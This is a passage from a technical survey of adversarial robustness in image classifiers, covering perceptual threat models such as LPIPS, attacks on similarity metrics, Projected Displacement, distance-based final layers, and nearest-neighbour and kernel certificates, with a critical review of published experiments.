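One approximation compares images inside a neural network. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on. At every position in a layer, the activations of the different channels form a vector, and LPIPS scales this vector to length 1. It then divides the layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate, and joins all the layers into one long vector φ(x). The distance is

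d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

In a network with five such layers and no negative activations, the distance cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. The original version of LPIPS also learns weights from human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2021) omits these weights and defines its threat model as the set of all images within an LPIPS distance ε of the original image.

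Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that limit how far a perturbation can move a network's activations. One of them, Perceptual PGD, repeatedly takes a step and then returns to the allowed set, as ordinary PGD does. Its best step is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss and J is a matrix recording how each activation responds to each pixel. This step goes further in directions that affect the activations less. If two separate directions raise the loss equally fast, but one moves the activations ten times as much, the attack goes a hundred times as far along the other. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step because calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation, and they approximate the return because the allowed set has an irregular shape.

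The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It looks for the image x̃ that maximises

loss(x̃) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε)

and adjusts λ to find an adversarial example within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a cheaper variant with no search over λ and no final return to the allowed set. It can measure distance with the activations of the network in training or with those of a fixed network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier.

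To check LPIPS distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered image for one second each, a quarter-second apart, and asked if the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven attacks at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength, computed with AlexNet, correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference, but a correlation between averages is weak evidence of how well LPIPS predicts what people notice in any single image.

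The table gives their percentage accuracy for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under an L∞ attack of 8/255, an L2 attack of 1, a spatial attack that shifts pixels smoothly, and a recolouring attack. The union excludes LPA, which has an LPIPS limit of 0.5.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Spatial | Recolour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
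| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four attacks, highest loss | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Perceptual training used none of the four attacks, yet it matched or exceeded the union accuracy of joint training on all four in a quarter of the time. The AlexNet version's higher union accuracy came with a 12-point loss of clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Laidlaw and colleagues added a fifth attack based on JPEG compression. Union accuracy was 32.5% with perceptual training, 12.3% with L2 training and 0.5% with L∞ training.

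Their explanation is that LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that people find similarly visible, while Lp distances for the same attacks vary widely. A single LPIPS radius can therefore cover all of them, whereas an L2 or L∞ radius would have to be very large. However, the LPA column shows that the networks have very little robustness within the perceptual threat model itself. On ImageNet-100, the best of them kept 2.4% accuracy under LPA. Perceptual training helps against the narrower attacks it covers, but it doesn't make a network safe against every change that people would miss.

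Perceptual attacks have since improved. *DASH* (2025) describes an attack that combines the outputs of several Lp attacks in stages, using learned weights to balance misclassification against visible distortion. In one comparison, this attack raised the success rate by 20.6% over AdvAD, an earlier perceptual attack. It also scored better on three automatic measures of image quality, although one of them, LPIPS, is itself vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Lp attacks thus remain useful for finding adversarial examples even when the image must look unchanged.

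### Attacks on the metric itself

A perceptual metric can fail by assigning a large distance to an invisible change or a small distance to an obvious one. The second failure is worse for a threat model because the allowed set then contains images that look nothing like the original.

*E-LPIPS* (2019) shows that LPIPS can fail in both directions. Its attacks produced images "wildly different" from the original at a small LPIPS distance, and tiny L2 changes that moved an image further in LPIPS than the average distance between two unrelated images. The E-LPIPS metric measures distance over an ensemble of random transformations of the two images. With both metrics held to the same limit, an attacker could move an image only a fifth as far in L2 under E-LPIPS as under LPIPS. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes often reverse a metric's ranking of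 which of two images is closer to a third.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how far training can fix this. Given a reference image and two others, the metric must choose the one that people judged more similar to the reference. The attacker may change the reference by up to 4/255 in L∞. The table gives the percentage of the metric's choices that match people's on two sets of human judgements. NIGHTS contains large synthetic images that differ in things like pose and shape, and BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various distortions.

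| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 74.7 | 29.2 |

DreamSim combines three large networks and was the leading metric on clean images. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains LPIPS adversarially. *LipSim* (2023) builds its metric on a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which provides robustness certificates. Croce and colleagues started from CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared feature space, and retrained its image encoder to match perturbed ImageNet photographs with their class names.

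This retraining also improved agreement with people on clean images, whereas adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues suggest that the retraining suppresses features with no meaning for people. Longer attacks and one that used no gradients did not change the results much, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. The low BAPPS scores still show that the metric is fragile when judging small distortions.

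Croce and colleagues tested a practical use, image filtering, by classifying images as pornographic or safe according to the most similar labelled image. They then perturbed the pornographic images by up to 8/255 to make them pass as safe. Detection fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with a version retrained to keep the features of perturbed images close to those of the clean originals.

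These tests mostly address the first failure, large distances for invisible changes. LipSim's certificate has the same limit, since a function that never stretches distances can still map two very different images to the same point. Croce and colleagues offer some evidence on the second failure, small distances between images that look different. They started from a grey picture and adjusted its pixels until its features matched those of a chosen photograph. Ordinary CLIP produced noise that scored as similar to the photograph under the metric, while robust CLIP produced recognisable content. The result is encouraging but qualitative, and they did not use the metric to train a robust classifier.

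*Double Down on Defense* (2026) evaluates perceptual hashes, short codes that should stay the same when an image changes slightly. It tests eight hashing systems against adaptive attacks and also counts how often unrelated images match. Any test of a robust metric needs such a count, because a metric can always gain robustness by treating more images as similar.

### Projected Displacement

A perceptual metric measures how different two images look. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far a change goes towards another class. It calls a direction unsafe at an input x if moving far enough along it changes the true class while staying within the range of valid images. For each unsafe direction, the method takes the part of the perturbation that points that way and divides its length by the distance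 to the class boundary. The largest result is called the threat, and a perturbation with a threat below 1 cannot change the true class.

Nobody knows the true boundaries, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training data:

1. Choose k representative training points from every class other than that of x. They use 50, spread out to cover the class.
2. Treat the direction from x to each representative x̃ as unsafe.
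3. Assume that the boundary lies at a fraction β of the way to x̃. They use one half.

The estimated threat of a perturbation δ is then

threat(x, δ) = max over x̃ of max(0, δ·(x̃ − x)) / (β‖x̃ − x‖²)

With β = ½, the threat is at most 1 exactly when x + δ is at least as close to x, in L2 distance, as it is to every representative of another class.

For example, suppose x is at (0, 0) and the other classes have representatives at P = (4, 0) and Q = (0, 2). The denominators are ½ × 16 = 8 for P and ½ × 4 = 2 for Q. All four perturbations below have an L2 length of 1.5.

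| δ | Towards P | Towards Q | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1.5) | 0 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.9, 1.2) | 3.6/8 = 0.45 | 2.4/2 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (−1.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1, the allowed set contains every point whose first coordinate is at most 2 and whose second is at most 1, so it is unbounded to the left and below. In general the set is an intersection of half-spaces, so an attack can return to it much more easily than to an LPIPS ball.

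The same example shows how much the threat depends on the training data. If the training set also has a point of another class at (−1, 0), the threat of the last perturbation rises from 0 to 3. If Q is missing, the threat of (0, 1.5) falls from 1.5 to 0. The calculation also requires the class of x, so it can be used to guide training and testing on labelled data but cannot be used to screen inputs whose class is unknown.

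Muthukumar and colleagues compared harmless and unsafe changes to ImageNet images. The harmless changes were 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at five severities each. The unsafe changes were differences between two images of different classes. Many corruptions had L∞ sizes as large as those of the unsafe changes, so no L∞ radius could separate the two groups. Projected Displacement and DreamSim both had thresholds that included most corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes. Projected Displacement did not require a pretrained vision network or human judgements of similarity.

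This was an easy test, because replacing one whole photograph with another is a drastic change. If δ leads to a representative, its threat is at least 2 by construction. A small edit that changes the class is harder to catch. The threat is at most 2‖δ‖/D, where D is the L2 distance from x to the nearest representative of another class. Two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels whose values typically differ by 0.3 are about 116 apart. If D is 116, swapping the goldfinch for a pineapple, an L2 change of 19, has a threat of at most 0.33 and counts as safe. The measure can also overstate the threat of a change that preserves the class. In Muthukumar and colleagues' own example, a photograph of a rose hip, a motion blur that leaves the fruit recognisable has a threat of 1.30.

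Extra information about the task can help measure the threat of a change. For example, a segmentation program can pick out the main object in an image. Counting only that object's pixels raised the threat of one foreground change from 0.68 to 1.78 and reduced that of a background change from 1.4 to 0.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested existing robust networks by running L∞ attacks with a radius of 16/255 and then reducing the threat of each perturbation. The best network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's from 4% to 17%. Higher accuracy was expected because the allowed changes were a subset of the L∞ ball. They note that attacks designed for the new threat model would often result in lower accuracy.

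### Wasserstein and spatial distances

Wasserstein distance is the amount of brightness that must be moved to turn one image into another, multiplied by how far it moves. Shifting the line of twenty white pixels by one pixel gives a distance of 20, and shifting it by five pixels gives 100. The L2 change is 6.3 in both cases. Wasserstein distance therefore stays small for slight shifts and blurring, which L2 exaggerates. The basic form requires both images to have the same total brightness, so it can't measure the change when an image gets lighter overall. Computing the distance requires solving an optimisation problem over possible movements, and an attack has to solve a similar problem at every step. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) approximated the solution using Sinkhorn iterations.

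A spatial threat model limits the movement directly, for example to rotations of a few degrees and shifts of a few pixels. This leaves so few parameters that a tester can try a fine grid of combinations. More flexible attacks let each pixel move separately along a smooth field, which requires a gradient search. Protection against movement is largely separate from protection against noise. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained on a flexible spatial attack kept 53.9% accuracy under that attack but 0.1% under L∞ attacks.

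Neither distance guarantees that the class stays the same. For example, moving the upper right-hand stroke of a 3 to the left turns it into something close to a 5.

### When to use another distance

An Lp norm is still the better choice when the attacker is limited to adding faint noise or changing a few pixels, or when the application needs a robustness certificate. In Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison, perceptual training with the network's own activations produced accuracy under L∞ attack 19 points lower than L∞ training did.

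Another distance is worth using when the attacker can make any change that people will overlook. If the likely attacks are known, the classifier can be trained on all of them jointly, though *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) points out that such methods assume a complete list in advance. Without such a list, perceptual training is a reasonable choice. The test should then include spatial and recolouring attacks as well as LPA, since a high score on the first two is weak evidence of robustness to LPA.

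Projected Displacement suits data that have no perceptual metric, such as sensor readings, if the training set covers the other classes well. Recomputing the threats with more representatives is an easy way to check that coverage. Projected Displacement can miss small edits that change the class, so combining it with an Lp limit is safer than using it alone.

Whichever distance is used, people should label a sample of images altered at the intended radius before anyone trains a classifier with that radius. The sample should include images edited by hand to change the class, because at an L∞ radius of 0.4, a person using an image editor produced more than twice as many label changes as Tramèr and colleagues' program.

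## Choosing the last layer: inner products, class centres or nearest neighbours

Four common rules for the last layer compare the feature vector z with one stored vector per class:

- The inner-product rule, which most networks use in a linear (or fully connected) last layer, picks the class with the highest score w_i·z + b_i. Training sets the weights w_i and the offsets b_i.
- The Euclidean-centre rule stores a centre c_i for each class, often the average feature vector of its training images, and picks the class with the nearest centre in L2 distance.
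- The cosine rule picks the centre that makes the smallest angle with z. The score is z·c_i / (‖z‖‖c_i‖).
- The Mahalanobis rule also picks the nearest centre, but a step counts for less in directions where the features vary a lot. The squared distance is (z − c_i)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − c_i), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. All classes may share one Σ, or each may have its own.

A nearest-neighbour rule instead stores the labelled training points and takes a vote among the closest ones.

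Distances look safer than inner products because a feature vector far from all the training data can still have a large inner product with some weight vector. Radial basis units can reject such inputs, as covered in the discussion of outliers. A plain nearest-centre rule also uses distances, but it cannot reject these inputs, and its choice of class can be rewritten as an inner-product rule.

### Why choosing the nearest centre is a linear rule

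The squared distance to a centre expands into three terms:

‖z − c_i‖² = ‖z‖² − 2c_i·z + ‖c_i‖²

The first term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which centre is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 leaves the score

c_i·z − ½‖c_i‖²

This is an inner-product rule with weights c_i and offsets −½‖c_i‖². Its boundaries are flat, and the usual margin formula applies in feature space.

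The reverse conversion, from an inner-product layer to a nearest-centre rule, nearly always works too. Adding the same vector u to every weight vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so the decisions stay the same. The conversion needs a u that makes every offset equal to −½‖w_i + u‖², up to a shared constant. With K classes, this gives K − 1 linear equations with one unknown per feature. A solution exists if the differences between the weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least K − 1 features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With the features fixed, the two kinds of layer can therefore produce the same boundaries, and only the weights and offsets found by training can differ.

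The cosine rule is also linear, because dividing every score by ‖z‖ doesn't change which score is largest. Its weight vectors have length 1 and its offsets are zero. With a shared Σ, the Mahalanobis rule has weights Σ⁻¹c_i and offsets −½c_iᵀΣ⁻¹c_i.

For example, suppose class A is centred at (1, 1), class B is centred at (4, 5), and z is (−2, 5). For the Mahalanobis rule, suppose the two features are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, respectively.

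| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 6 | A |
| Inner product with offsets of −1 and −20.5 | 2 | −3.5 | A |
| Inner product without offsets | 3 | 17 | B |
| Cosine | 0.39 | 0.49 | B |
| Mahalanobis distance | 4.1 | 2 | B |

The first two rules always agree. The inner-product scores differ by 5.5 and the weight vectors are 5 apart, so z has a margin of 5.5/5 = 1.1. The other rules disagree because they turn the same centres into different weights and offsets. Doubling z doubles its distance from the boundary but leaves both cosines unchanged, so the gap between cosine scores is not a margin.

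### When the boundaries are not flat

If each class has its own covariance matrix, the term zᵀΣ_i⁻¹z no longer cancels between classes, so the boundaries curve. If class A in the example has a variance of 1 in every direction and class B a variance of 4, z is assigned to A only if it is less than half as far from A's centre as from B's. The region for A is then a disc of radius 3.3, so no point in it can have a margin larger than 3.3. Separate matrices are also hard to estimate. With 512 features, each has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class.

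Using several centres per class also bends the boundary. Each class's score is then the highest of several linear scores, so the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. The one-nearest-neighbour rule is the extreme case, in which every training point is a centre.

### The sensitivity argument for distances

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, argues that distance layers are more robust because their scores are less sensitive to changes in the features. Let e be a change in the feature vector, θ the angle between z and a weight vector w, and γ the angle between e and w. The inner product then changes by the fraction

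‖e‖·|cos γ| / (‖z‖·|cos θ|)

while the distance to a centre c changes by a fraction of at most ‖e‖ / ‖z − c‖. The first fraction is at least as large whenever |cos θ| ≤ |cos γ|·|sin θ′|, where θ′ is the angle between z and c. In a space with many dimensions, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular, so cos θ is close to zero and the condition nearly always holds for a change along w. Wang measured the angles in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged 67° between a feature vector and the weight vector of its own class, and 90° for other classes.

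The argument is based on relative changes in single scores, but the predicted class depends on the gap between scores. An inner product that rises from 0.01 to 0.11 has grown by 1,000%, but this doesn't change the prediction if another class has a score of 10.

The two-class example shows this too. Moving z by 0.5 straight towards the boundary changes the inner products with the two centres by 23% and 19%, but the distances by only 3% and 5%. Yet the distance rule and the inner-product rule with offsets have the same boundary, so both predict a different class once z has moved 1.1 in that direction. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and does not settle the effect on the predicted class.

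A distance layer might still help if the extractor is trained with it, since the features would then differ. Wang trained two ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, one with each kind of layer, and the one with the distance layer kept much more of its accuracy under small L∞ perturbations. However, the comparison relied on APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size but still depends on useful gradients. Ordinary training rarely produces robust networks, so gradient masking is a plausible explanation for the result.

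### A distance layer on networks that are already robust

Wang's main experiments start from published networks with adversarial training. The extractor stays frozen, and the new last layer works in four steps:

1. The network's original inner-product layer predicts a class for every image in a batch.
2. For each class, the new layer averages the features of the images with that prediction, which gives a batch centre.
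3. A learned linear map combines each batch centre with a dataset-wide centre, a running average of features from labelled training images.
4. Each image goes to the class with the nearest combined centre.

Wang trained the new parts on attacked images, for one pass over CIFAR-10 and two each over CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after changing the layer. The L∞ radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The ranks come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

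| Dataset | Network (rank) | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (1) | 93.7 → 91.9 | 74.1 → 76.4 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 (5) | 93.4 → 92.0 | 71.3 → 72.9 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 (9) | 92.9 → 91.8 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
| | WideResNet-70-16 (43) | 85.3 → 82.8 | 58.0 → 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (1) | 73.6 → 73.6 | 42.7 → 43.1 |
| | WideResNet-28-10 (4) | 73.1 → 72.9 | 38.6 → 39.4 |
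| | WideResNet-34-20 (17) | 65.9 → 65.9 | 31.5 → 33.3 |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (1) | 78.5 → 78.0 | 58.3 → 60.6 |
| | ConvNeXt-L (6) | 77.8 → 76.1 | 58.5 → 60.5 |
| | ConvNeXt-T (16) | 72.8 → 68.4 | 48.1 → 49.6 |
| | ViT-B (26) | 68.0 → 67.7 | 33.0 → 35.7 |

Robust accuracy rose in every case, but clean accuracy usually fell. The smallest gains mean little, because Wang tested on only 2,500 images, a quarter of the CIFAR test set. Each figure therefore has a standard error of up to one point, though the error in a difference may be smaller because both layers were tested on the same images.

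The comparison also favours the new layer, because Wang re-tested the original networks without giving them the same extra training. A fair control would fine-tune the original inner-product layer on the same attacked images, with the same loss and for the same time. Without that control, the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using distances and how much from the extra training.

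Wang also removed parts of the design, using the Swin-L network on ImageNet:

| Last layer | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Original inner-product layer | 78.5 | 58.3 |
| Full design | 78.0 | 60.6 |
| No dataset-wide centres | 78.4 | 58.4 |
| No learned mixing | 78.2 | 58.8 |
| Plain distance layer | 76.5 | 55.1 |
| Full design, with inner products in the last step | 73.1 | 55.3 |

The plain distance layer did worse than the original on both measures, although by the sensitivity argument it should have been more robust. Wang attributes this to plain distances discriminating poorly among so many classes. But Swin-L has 1,536 features, enough for some set of centres to reproduce the original layer's decisions exactly, so the problem is probably how the centres were fitted. On CIFAR-100, however, a plain distance layer improved one network's accuracy under a single APGD attack by 4.6%.

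The bottom row does not show that distances are better either. For any given centres, inner products with offsets of −½‖c_i‖² would give the same decisions as distances, so the lower accuracy must come from different offsets or different fitted values.

### Wang's surrogate attacks

Wang points out that the new layer masks gradients. Step 1 assigns each image to a single predicted class, so a tiny change to an image can switch that class and make the batch centres jump. A gradient calculated before the jump poorly predicts the loss after it. Wang therefore attacks two smoother versions of the model and tests the resulting images on the real one. The first version uses the original inner-product layer. The second uses a soft version of the new layer, in which each image contributes to every batch centre in proportion to its predicted probabilities. A third attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients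 and works directly on the real model.

This is much better than running PGD on the new layer alone, but it leaves some doubt. Wang used 40 attack steps instead of the standard 100 and left out FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Wang estimates that the lighter testing raises all the accuracies by about half a point. Wang also reports the lowest accuracy across the attacks. If that means the lowest of the separate accuracies, the result is too high. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and one attack flips images 1 to 20 while another flips images 11 to 30. Accuracy is 80% under each attack, but only 70% of the images withstand both.

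Another problem is that an image's predicted class can change when the other images in its batch change. In a batch of 64 ImageNet images, the size used for fine-tuning, at least 936 of the 1,000 classes have no image assigned to them, and their batch centres are zero. Robust accuracy normally describes single inputs, but here it also depends on how the tester forms the batches. Wang does not report how the results change with batch size. Testing should cover single images, differently mixed batches and an attacker who submits several images at once.

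### Three last layers on the same features

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) come closest to an independent test in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They trained a small convolutional network with an ordinary linear layer, froze the extractor and fitted two other last layers to the same features. One was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to give a wide margin. The other had one centre per class. Each centre was the feature vector of a stored image, and training adjusted the pixels of that image.

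The choice of layer made little difference to clean accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, the linear layer scored 73.2%, the SVM 78.1% and the centres 76.4%. Khan and colleagues also used an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction. On MNIST, the average length of this change was 1.57 for the centres and 0.91 for each of the other two layers. The centres also required longer perturbations on CIFAR-10, about 0.19 on average. But no layer provided robustness by itself. Under PGD on MNIST, the accuracy of all three was near zero by an L∞ radius of 0.2.

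Khan and colleagues attribute the advantage to the margin of the centre rule, which they say an ordinary linear layer lacks. That cannot be the reason, because all three layers are linear rules on the same features and the same margin formula applies to each. Either the centres ended up with better weights and offsets, or the attacks on them were weaker, and the experiment does not show which. The FGSM and PGD attacks raised the cross-entropy loss for the linear layer and the SVM, but raised the centres' own training loss for the centres. PGD also started from only one random point. The Carlini–Wagner results were unstable, with the linear layer's average rising from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs on Imagenette.

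A tester can settle the question simply by copying the centres into an ordinary linear layer, with weights c_i and offsets −½‖c_i‖², and attacking all three layers with the same loss. Khan and colleagues already copied the SVM into a linear layer in this way. The tester can also compare the exact margins in feature space, which requires no attack. Until someone does this, there is little reason to expect single class centres to be more robust than a well-fitted linear layer. Caution is also warranted because attackers later broke several centre-based defences, as the discussion of failed geometric defences describes.

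### The certificate from hit and miss distances

Distances do have one practical advantage, a certificate that is easy to compute. Let h be the distance from an input to the nearest stored point of the predicted class (the hit) and m the distance to the nearest stored point of any other class (the miss). If the input moves by r, the triangle inequality limits the change in each distance to r. The hit is then at most h + r away and the miss at least m − r away. The prediction cannot change as long as h + r < m − r, so the certified radius is

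(m − h) / 2

The certificate holds in whatever norm the rule uses to measure distance, and for class centres as well as training points. However, it can underestimate the exact margin. In the two-class example, the distances are 5 and 6, so the certified radius is 0.5, although the exact margin is 1.1. The certified radius and the exact margin are equal only when the input lies on the straight line between the two stored points.

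If the rule operates on features, the certified radius has to be divided by the extractor's Lipschitz constant, unless the threat model itself uses a distance between features, as LPIPS does. If the rule compares the same activation vectors as LPIPS, half the gap is directly a certificate in LPIPS. Voráček and Hein (2022) built such a classifier for CIFAR-10, and Khan and colleagues report that it reached 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy. Perceptual adversarial training kept only 9.8% accuracy under attack. However, an attacker can still exploit images that LPIPS wrongly places far from the original.

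With k neighbours, the vote can't change unless the set of k nearest points changes, so half the gap between the distances to neighbours k and k + 1 is a certificate. This can be far too small. Suppose k is 3, class A's nearest points are at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and class B's are at 1.25 and 2.0. Half the gap between neighbours 3 and 4 is only 0.025. But B can win the vote only if its second-nearest point comes closer than A's second-nearest point, which gives a certificate of (2.0 − 1.1)/2, or 0.45.

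Attacks designed for other models are a poor test of a nearest-neighbour classifier's robustness. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared a nearest-neighbour rule on MNIST with an adversarially trained network, using an iterated form of the fast gradient sign method. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, the perturbations cut the network's accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour rule scored 78% on the same images. Its true robust accuracy must be far below 78%, because no classifier can beat guessing at that radius. They also designed an attack for nearest neighbours, which moves the image away from neighbours of the true class and towards those of other classes. The perturbed images began to look like digits of the target class.

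### How many neighbours to use

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that the robustness of k-nearest neighbours depends heavily on k. If k stays fixed while the training set grows, the distance to the nearest adversarial example shrinks to zero in places where the label is uncertain, meaning that identical inputs could belong to either of two classes.

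Small perturbations can fool a nearest-neighbour classifier because a large training set contains many small patches around any input, and in some of them all k neighbours happen to have the minority label. If 10% of labels are in the minority and k is 3, this happens in one patch in a thousand. Among 5,000 separate patches, the chance of at least one such patch is 99.3%, and an attacker only has to move the input into it. Accuracy can still be fairly high. With one neighbour and 10% minority labels, it approaches 82% as the training set grows.

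The second result is that robustness approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more likely label, if k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n). Here d is the number of inputs and n is the number of training points. For accuracy alone, k can grow much more slowly. For MNIST, with 784 inputs and 60,000 training images, √(dn log n) is about 23,000 before any constant factor. That is more than a third of the training set and several times the number of images of any one digit. It is an open question whether k has to be so large.

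The first result matters most for data with noisy or overlapping classes, such as medical records. Where the labels are certain and there is enough data, a small k is safe in the interior of a class. Dimension is another obstacle. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, links the rule's robustness to the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data really vary.

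### Removing training points

Instead of using thousands of neighbours, one can delete the training points that make the rule fragile. Suppose any two remaining points from different classes are at least s apart, and a test input lies at distance t from a remaining point of its own class. The nearest remaining point of another class is then at least s − t away, so the certified radius is at least s/2 − t. Deleting points increases s but may also increase t, so the method works best when the data are dense.

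Wang and colleagues' algorithm selects training points for a classifier that predicts from the single nearest neighbour. It first keeps every point whose label is clearly right and whose close neighbours clearly share that label. A label counts as clear if nearly all of a larger group of neighbours agree on it. With their settings and 2,000 training points, at least 95% of 157 neighbours must agree. The algorithm then adds as many other points as it can without leaving two points of different classes within a chosen distance of each other.

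The experiments compared this method with an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule and with versions that add attacked copies of the training points. It did best at every radius on a two-dimensional artificial dataset and on a task that predicts shellfish age from seven measurements. On MNIST 1s and 7s, it was slightly worse at small radii and better at large ones. The weaker result at small radii is consistent with the method needing dense training data, since 2,000 training images cover a 784-dimensional input space sparsely.

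Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, extended the idea to decision trees and random forests under the name adversarial pruning. They showed that it approximates the classifier with the best possible robust accuracy. This is a better target than the Bayes-optimal classifier, which maximises clean accuracy and may place its boundary very close to many inputs. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that pruning approaches the best possible robust accuracy as the training set grows, both for nearest neighbours and for kernel rules, which weight training points by their similarity to the input. These guarantees provide little assurance for small training sets.

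### Learned distances

A distance function can be learned from labelled data, for example by giving more weight to features that separate the classes. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (Touza, 2026) also lets the weights vary across the input space. The method stores a set of feature weights at each of four anchor points and blends the sets according to how close the input is to each anchor.

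The hit-and-miss certificate needs a correction here because moving the input also changes the distance function. Touza proves that a move of length r changes every distance by at most κr, so the certified radius is (m − h)/(2κ). The constant κ has one part for how much the metric can stretch distances and another for how quickly the metric changes from place to place. The second part is zero for a single global metric.

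The theorem explains what makes a local metric fragile, but its guarantee is very weak at Touza's settings. The second part of κ alone is about 4,800 times ϱ²/τ, where ϱ is the radius of a ball that contains the data and τ is the median squared distance from a training point to its closest anchor. Even if ϱ²/τ were only 1, a gap of 1 between the hit and miss distances would certify a radius of about 0.0001. Multiplying the whole metric by a constant doesn't increase this radius, because the gap and κ scale by the same factor.

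Touza tested the method on thirteen datasets, mostly small tables of measurements, after scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1. The table gives average percentage accuracy on the test points before and after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the median number of neighbours selected.

| Distance | No noise | Noise | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 87.4 | 83.6 | 6 |
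| Manhattan (L1) | 87.8 | 83.5 | 5 |
| Learned weights, same everywhere | 88.0 | 81.6 | 1 |
| Learned weights, varying by place | 87.7 | 81.9 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.7 | 70.3 | 4 |

The differences without noise were not statistically significant overall, but the learned weights lost more accuracy under noise. Touza attributes this to learning having favoured metrics in which a single nearest point dominates, so most runs selected k = 1. The Mahalanobis distance lost the most accuracy, probably because it magnifies differences, including noise, in directions where the data vary little. The results suggest that Euclidean or Manhattan distance is a sensible default for this kind of data, but they do not measure adversarial robustness, because random noise is a much milder test than an attack.

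A local metric can help when different features matter in different regions. On an artificial problem with that structure, it reached 93.2% accuracy, against 91.4% for global weights, which were learned but the same in every region. When Touza added eight irrelevant features, the local metric's accuracy fell to 83.1%, while the global weights still reached 90.4%.

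## Choosing a kernel and its length scale

Unlike a nearest-neighbour rule, a kernel machine gives every training point a vote, which fades with distance. Its score for an input x is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + α₂K(x, x₂) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training points, the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights α₁ to αₙ. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the predicted class. With more than two, each training point has a separate weight for every class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

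Training can use several losses. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared gap between the score and a target value. Kernel logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks. A kernel SVM minimises the hinge loss, which is zero for any point that lies on the right side of the boundary with some room to spare. A penalty of strength λ, called the ridge penalty in the first method, discourages large weights. (Losses that resist extreme training points belong to the discussion of outliers.)

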